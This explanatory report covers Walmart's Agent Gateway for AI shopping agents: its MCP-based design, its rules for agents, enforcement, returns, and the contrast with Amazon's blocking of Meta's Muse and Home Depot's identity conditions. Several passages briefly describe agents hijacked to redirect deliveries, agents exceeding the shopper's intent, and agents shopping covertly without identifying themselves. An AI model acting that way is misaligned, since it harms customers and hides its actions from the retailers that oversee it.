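Until Walmart publishes the rule, a customer with a strict budget should keep the default setting and approve every order. This loses much of the convenience of an agent that can shop alone, but no other setting is known to protect against both the $53 total and the duplicate order.

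### How an agent gets in and what gets it blocked

Walmart has to let an agent's developer into the Gateway, and the customer has to authorise the agent in their account. Walmart has not published its criteria for inviting developers, so a small company cannot tell in advance whether its agent would qualify or how long approval would take.

Home Depot has a more specific test. Its chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the retailer would admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, PYMNTS reports. Home Depot was still discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. Developers therefore know what their agents must provide, although Home Depot still has to decide what counts as proof of identity.

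An agent admitted through the gateway must follow Walmart's terms. Walmart calls these terms new, but *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) calls them updated, so some rules for agents may have existed before October. Sunil, citing The Verge, reports that an agent "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change the customer's payment method, and may access only the information it needs for the task. Walmart says it will block agents that break the rules.

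Walmart can enforce some of these rules much more easily than others:

| Rule | What Walmart can check | What Walmart cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Do not change the payment method | Whether the agent tries to change it | Very little, since the payment method is in Walmart's own records |
| Use only the necessary information | What data it gives the agent | What the agent's maker does with the data afterwards |
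| Do not exceed the shopper's intentions | Whether the order fits the profile's settings | What the customer actually asked the agent to do |

If the Gateway has no tool for changing a card, an agent that uses only the Gateway cannot change one, so the rule on payment methods would need almost no enforcement. Similarly, if card details are hidden from an agent, it cannot leak them. These are the most believable of Walmart's promises, even without an independent test.

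Walmart mostly has to enforce the rule about intentions after the purchase. If the agent orders fabric softener instead of detergent, Walmart learns of the mistake only when the customer complains, and may not be able to tell whether the agent or the customer was at fault. None of the controls Walmart has described gives it a list of acceptable goods, which AP2's checkout mandate would provide.

The terms may also not cover delivery addresses. The reported rules forbid changes to the payment method but do not mention the address. To stop a hijacked agent from sending the detergent to a stranger, Walmart would need a separate check, such as requiring confirmation of every new address.

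Blocking an agent could affect one customer or millions. If one copy of Muse misbehaved because somebody had hijacked it, Walmart could block that profile without affecting other Muse users. If Meta had designed Muse to break the terms, Walmart would have a reason to block it everywhere, as Amazon did in September. The public accounts do not explain how Walmart would choose between these two responses, or whether a developer could appeal.

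### When the agent buys the wrong thing

If an agent does not act as intended, the customer can use Walmart's returns process, according to EconoTimes. The customer who received fabric softener would therefore deal with Walmart instead of having to persuade the agent's maker to pay. This is especially useful for small purchases like that $14 bottle, where a three-way dispute would not be worth the effort.

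The promise refers to the returns process and does not commit Walmart to refunding every wrong purchase. If the ordinary return conditions apply, a customer who opens the softener before noticing the error could have a weaker claim. Fresh food is a harder case because returning it cannot undo the loss, as when an agent orders 12 pints of milk. Walmart has not explained whether it would recover any of the cost from the agent's maker.

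A customer who confirmed the softener on Walmart's screen would probably have a weaker complaint than one who set a $50 limit and left the agent to shop. Walmart's statement covers agents that do not act "as intended", but does not specify whose record of the customer's intentions counts.

Some goods may be off limits to agents, although none of the published accounts of the terms lists any exclusions. Alcohol and prescription medicines already require checks on the buyer, and an agent's $50 limit does not meet those requirements. A developer would need the full list of exclusions before offering to restock a customer's cupboards, because one item the agent cannot buy, such as a bottle of wine, may delay the rest of the order.

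## Why Walmart chose MCP and what that leaves open

Walmart has explained why it wants agents to have their own way to access its store, but does not appear to have explained why it chose MCP. Its stated reasons would apply equally well to several other designs. The reasons for choosing MCP are inferences from Walmart's earlier work and the drawbacks of the alternatives.

### What Walmart has said

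Walmart's announcement describes two problems with the way agents shop now. Using a website designed for people is "slow and error-prone" for agents, and they sometimes get stuck. They also sign in with the customer's details, so the order history doesn't show whether the customer or the agent bought an item. In the passages that Rijo quotes, Walmart adds that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone".

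On the day of the announcement, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told a San Francisco conference that the company was preparing for a world in which agents are mainstream (Сизов, 2026, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway*).

Almost 17 months earlier, in May 2025, Walmart (2025) wrote that retailers needed to connect customers' shopping agents to the retailers' own internal agents. BGR described a second possibility Walmart was considering, in which agents would browse websites as people do. The Gateway is closer to the first idea, although an outside agent calls Walmart's tools and doesn't need to talk to a Walmart agent.

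Hari Vasudev, Walmart's US technology chief, told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to build the technology "as open as I can", but that working with a particular AI company would depend on the economics. The Gateway follows this division quite closely, since it uses an open protocol but is available only to invited developers.

### Why MCP was a likely choice

Walmart's engineers already knew MCP. eWeek's *Walmart’s Simplifying Shopping & Operations With AI ‘Super Agents’* reports that the company was adopting it to connect its "super agents", four systems for customers, staff, business partners and software developers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Walmart's internal platform for building agents supported MCP and A2A by August 2025. Chain Store Age's *Walmart introduces AI platform super agents* reports that another internal system, WIBEY, used MCP to find and reach agents and A2A to pass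 tasks between them.

This experience would have made an MCP server cheaper and less risky to build. It would have helped less with the shopping rules, because an internal agent that checks stock doesn't need a customer's spending limit.

MCP also has wide support among agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belong to the foundation that hosts it, and a developer whose agent already uses MCP has the software to list and call Walmart's tools. If Walmart had created its own message format, it would have had to persuade developers to support it.

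Observers also see a commercial motive for welcoming agents. EMARKETER argued in 2025 that early movers such as Walmart would gain an outsized advantage. PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that shoppers who arrive through AI agents are more inclined to buy, and that many have already made up their minds. Some of them would probably have bought from Walmart anyway, so the higher conversion rate does not show how many sales the agents added. This motive explains why Walmart would let agents in but not why it chose MCP, since it could have let them in without it.

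### Walmart's five options

| Option | Which agents could connect | What their developers must build | What Walmart controls | What data Walmart keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Agents that support MCP and have Walmart's approval | Support for Walmart's tools and rules | Access, tools, product ranking and spending limits | Searches, orders and the customer's full history |
| UCP interface | Agents that support UCP and meet Walmart's conditions | A UCP connection that also works at other shops | Access, prices and checkout, but not the shared formats | Much the same as with an MCP server |
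| Tools on its web pages | Agents in a browser that supports WebMCP | Support for WebMCP | The tools and the page around them | Searches, orders and activity on the page |
| Private interface | A few chosen partners | A separate connection for Walmart | Almost everything, by contract | Whatever the contract allows |
| Blocking agents | None, except those that escape detection | Nothing | Whom to refuse, if it can recognise agents | Full data on people who visit the site themselves, and none on those who go elsewhere |

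A private interface gives Walmart the most control but becomes expensive as the number of agents grows. If 10 agents each need a private connection to 20 retailers, they need 200 connections in total. With one fully shared standard, each company builds its side once, for a total of 30 implementations. MCP falls somewhere in between because the companies share a method for sending messages but not necessarily what the messages contain.

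For now, the Gateway resembles a private interface because Walmart chooses who may use it. Unlike with a private interface, Walmart could admit thousands more developers without redesigning the Gateway.

Approval could still take weeks. Walmart's *Get started as an approved Solution Provider* allows three to five weeks to approve a company that makes software for Walmart's sellers. The *Terms and Conditions* for its existing developer interfaces also let Walmart demand free test accounts, monitor use and make changes that break developers' software. These documents don't cover the Gateway, but they show the kind of control Walmart is used to.

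WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents, would have avoided slow, error-prone browsing without a separate server. But it works inside the customer's live session, so the agent's orders would again mix with the customer's unless Walmart found a way to label them. A customer who wanted an agent to reorder detergent overnight would also need a browser running somewhere.

With a UCP interface, Walmart would not have had to design its own cart and checkout formats. UCP can run over an MCP server, so Walmart could have chosen both.

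### What MCP leaves to each retailer

MCP gave Walmart a standard way to describe tools, receive requests and check access tokens. Walmart still had to make most of the decisions that matter in a purchase:

| Decision | What MCP provides | What Walmart has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents to admit | Optional rules for access tokens | Whom to invite and when to block an agent |
| How to describe products and orders | A way to publish a schema | The fields in the schema, unless it borrows UCP's |
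| How much an agent may spend | A way to pause and ask for more input | Spending limits and when to ask for confirmation |
| What the agent may do | No commercial terms | Rules on data, payment methods and returns |

Other retailers make these decisions differently, so an agent built for Walmart's server may need new work elsewhere. Suppose Walmart's server returns the total for the $42 order in dollars, in an invented format:

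```
{ "order_total": 42.00 }
```

A shop that uses UCP would return the same total in cents:

```
{ "totals": [ { "type": "total", "amount": 4200 } ] }
```

Software written for the first format would not find `order_total` at the second shop. If it found the amount but read it as dollars, it would reject the order for being $4,150 over the limit.

A good AI model can often work out such differences from the tools' descriptions. In the test by Steiner and colleagues, agents did almost as well without a shared format as with one. Unfamiliar formats may therefore be a smaller obstacle than getting permission to connect.

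Salesforce, whose software runs many retailers' online shops, has its own MCP service for shopping. Its *Agentic MCP Shopper Tools Quick Start (Pilot)* requires a Salesforce login token and a specific permission for shopping agents, neither of which an agent approved by Walmart would have.

A shared format doesn't remove this obstacle. In the Shopify forum post *How do we get access to Checkout MCP for my dev store?*, a developer was already using MCP to search a shop's products and wanted to add payment. When the developer requested the list of checkout tools, Shopify's server returned an authentication error. The server's address ended in `/api/ucp/mcp`, which suggests that it used UCP's standard formats.

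The developer also has to follow each retailer's terms. According to TechSpot, Target makes customers responsible for reviewing what their agents do and does not promise that an agent will act exactly as intended. Target's normal returns policy still covers purchases made through Gemini. Walmart requires approval for each order by default, so an agent that serves both retailers might need a different approval procedure for each.

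### Does the Gateway use UCP or PAP?

No public document appears to say whether the Gateway uses UCP's formats or PAP's sign-in. Both are possible, and both are unconfirmed.

Walmart has good reason to use UCP, since it helped develop the protocol and already uses it with Gemini. Reusing UCP's product and order formats would save work for Walmart and for developers who support the protocol. But Walmart may have wanted functions that UCP does not define, such as finding a customer's usual brand, and could have designed all its tools from scratch.

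The case for **PAP** is weaker. Walmart was a founding supporter, but the first draft came out only 12 days before the Gateway. Walmart might have seen the work earlier, or it could add PAP later.

The published sign-in steps do not show whether Walmart uses PAP, UCP's identity linking or MCP's ordinary access rules. Rijo reports that Walmart creates a profile automatically when an agent first shops through the Gateway, and that the customer links it by signing in to their Walmart account. Any of them could support this process, because all three build on OAuth.

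An invited developer could probably find out in minutes whether Walmart uses UCP. If the Gateway's list of tools included `create_checkout` with UCP's inputs, Walmart would almost certainly be using the protocol. A discovery file that listed the Gateway would be strong evidence that Walmart uses PAP.

Whether the Gateway uses UCP matters most to smaller developers. If it does, an agent that can already buy from Shopify's merchants might need little more than Walmart's approval and some testing. If Walmart designed its own formats, developers have another set of tools to maintain.

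### Sparky and the earlier partnerships

Walmart's own shopping assistant, Sparky, predates all its partnerships with outside AI companies. It launched in Walmart's app in June 2025 and finds products, summarises reviews and helps people prepare for occasions, according to Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025).

In October 2025, Walmart announced that customers would be able to buy its products in ChatGPT through Instant Checkout (Walmart, 2025). After Instant Checkout produced disappointing sales, Walmart brought Sparky into ChatGPT instead. Grocery Dive reports that shoppers now move from ChatGPT into a Walmart environment that handles linked accounts, loyalty and payment.

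Walmart (2026) said in January that it had built the shopping experience for Gemini itself and would connect it through UCP. Customers complete their purchases in Walmart's checkout, according to Retail Dive. RetailWire's *Walmart Partners with Google To Pioneer Agent-Led Commerce* (2026) adds that customers who link their accounts get suggestions based on past purchases and can add new items to a cart they have already started.

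Walmart's Daniel Danker explained the approach at an investor conference that month. Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* quotes him describing how Gemini calls up Walmart's agent, which then appears "like a window inside of Gemini". Danker saw outside agents as a way to grow, as long as Walmart stayed visible to the customer. Walmart has said more formally that customers should keep their choice of agent while retailers keep control of the shopping experience.

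The Gateway may give Walmart a smaller part in the conversation. In Gemini, Walmart's agent could ask what the customer wants to wash and suggest dishwasher tablets. An outside agent using the Gateway can have that conversation itself and send Walmart only two searches and an order. Walmart gives up some influence over what customers buy to reach those whose agents don't include Sparky.

It is unclear whether Meta's Muse has moved to the Gateway or still uses a separate connection. Meta and Walmart had announced a partnership by late September, before the Gateway existed, and Walmart now lists Muse with ChatGPT and Gemini among its integrations.

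Sparky could also compete with the agents Walmart lets in. Danker hopes Walmart will eventually predict when a household is about to run out of laundry detergent and send more before it does. A customer's own agent might also be tracking the household's detergent, with permission to compare Walmart's price with other retailers' prices.

Mohamed Amer, a strategy consultant, argued in the comments on RetailWire's January report that Walmart offered convenience without real choice. Only approved partners could reach its product data, Amer wrote, and customers could not tell whether those partners' agents served them or the platforms. The first complaint largely holds while the Gateway remains invitation-only, but Walmart could resolve it by opening the Gateway to any developer who meets published conditions. That would not resolve the second complaint, because an independent agent can also favour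 whoever pays its maker.

### Why Amazon blocks Muse

When Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, it complained about hidden identity and stored login details. According to Sunil, it also said that Meta had not obtained permission to use the site. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its shop out of the service, without success.

Amazon made similar complaints about Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity of using its shopping agent covertly and demanded that it identify its agents, according to EconoTimes. Amazon sued the following month, and a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from the site in early 2026. That order is probably the injunction that an appeals court vacated in August.

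According to Huxiu's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), Amazon also thinks that outside assistants are not yet good enough and are no more convenient than going straight to a retailer's site. It promotes its own AI tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me.

According to Huxiu, Neil Saunders of the research company GlobalData sees other motives. He thinks that Amazon is protecting its closed system and that it worries about the effect of agents on advertising. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, mostly from brands and sellers that pay for prominent positions. If Muse chooses a product for a customer, the customer may never see the sponsored products at the top of the page.

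Greg Buzek of IHL Group, which studies retail technology, considers data more important. Muse can collect Amazon's prices and product descriptions without Amazon learning who is shopping, what they want or why they chose one product over another. On its own site, Amazon can observe much of this and use it to improve recommendations and sell advertising.

Amazon has not confirmed these motives, but they fit its behaviour. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI. The security complaints could also be sincere, since an unidentified agent that holds customers' passwords is a real risk. If Meta made Muse identify itself, stopped storing login details and asked for permission, and Amazon still refused, advertising and data would be the more convincing explanation.

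Walmart also sells advertising, so agents threaten some of its income too. It can limit the damage by deciding which products the Gateway shows and in what order. Amazon could do the same with its own gateway, so advertising doesn't fully explain the difference between the two companies.

### Home Depot's conditions

Home Depot allows agents but requires them to identify themselves and their customers. It already shows its products in ChatGPT, according to Grocery Dive. It therefore seems comfortable with AI companies displaying its products, but wants to know more before an agent uses its shop.

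The conditions suggest two reasons, although Home Depot has said little about its reasons. An agent with a known maker is easier to distinguish from a fraudster and easier to block if it misbehaves. Knowing the customer also lets Home Depot keep a record of who bought what, which addresses part of Buzek's concern about data. Home Depot would still not learn why the agent chose one drill over another.

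### How many customers want an agent to buy

The disagreement between retailers may have little effect on sales for now. In a Gartner survey cited by Huxiu, only 11% of consumers were willing to let AI decide on low-risk everyday purchases, such as detergent, while 31% would let it narrow the options. Among people who had used AI shopping tools, 54% said they still had to check all the information themselves, which supports Amazon's view that the tools save little effort.

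Interest was higher in an August 2025 YouGov poll cited by EMARKETER, in which 42% of US adults were at least somewhat likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price. No agent can guarantee that while large retailers keep it out, so Amazon's block makes such a service harder to offer. Saunders thinks Amazon may reconsider if outside assistants begin to influence a large share of purchases.
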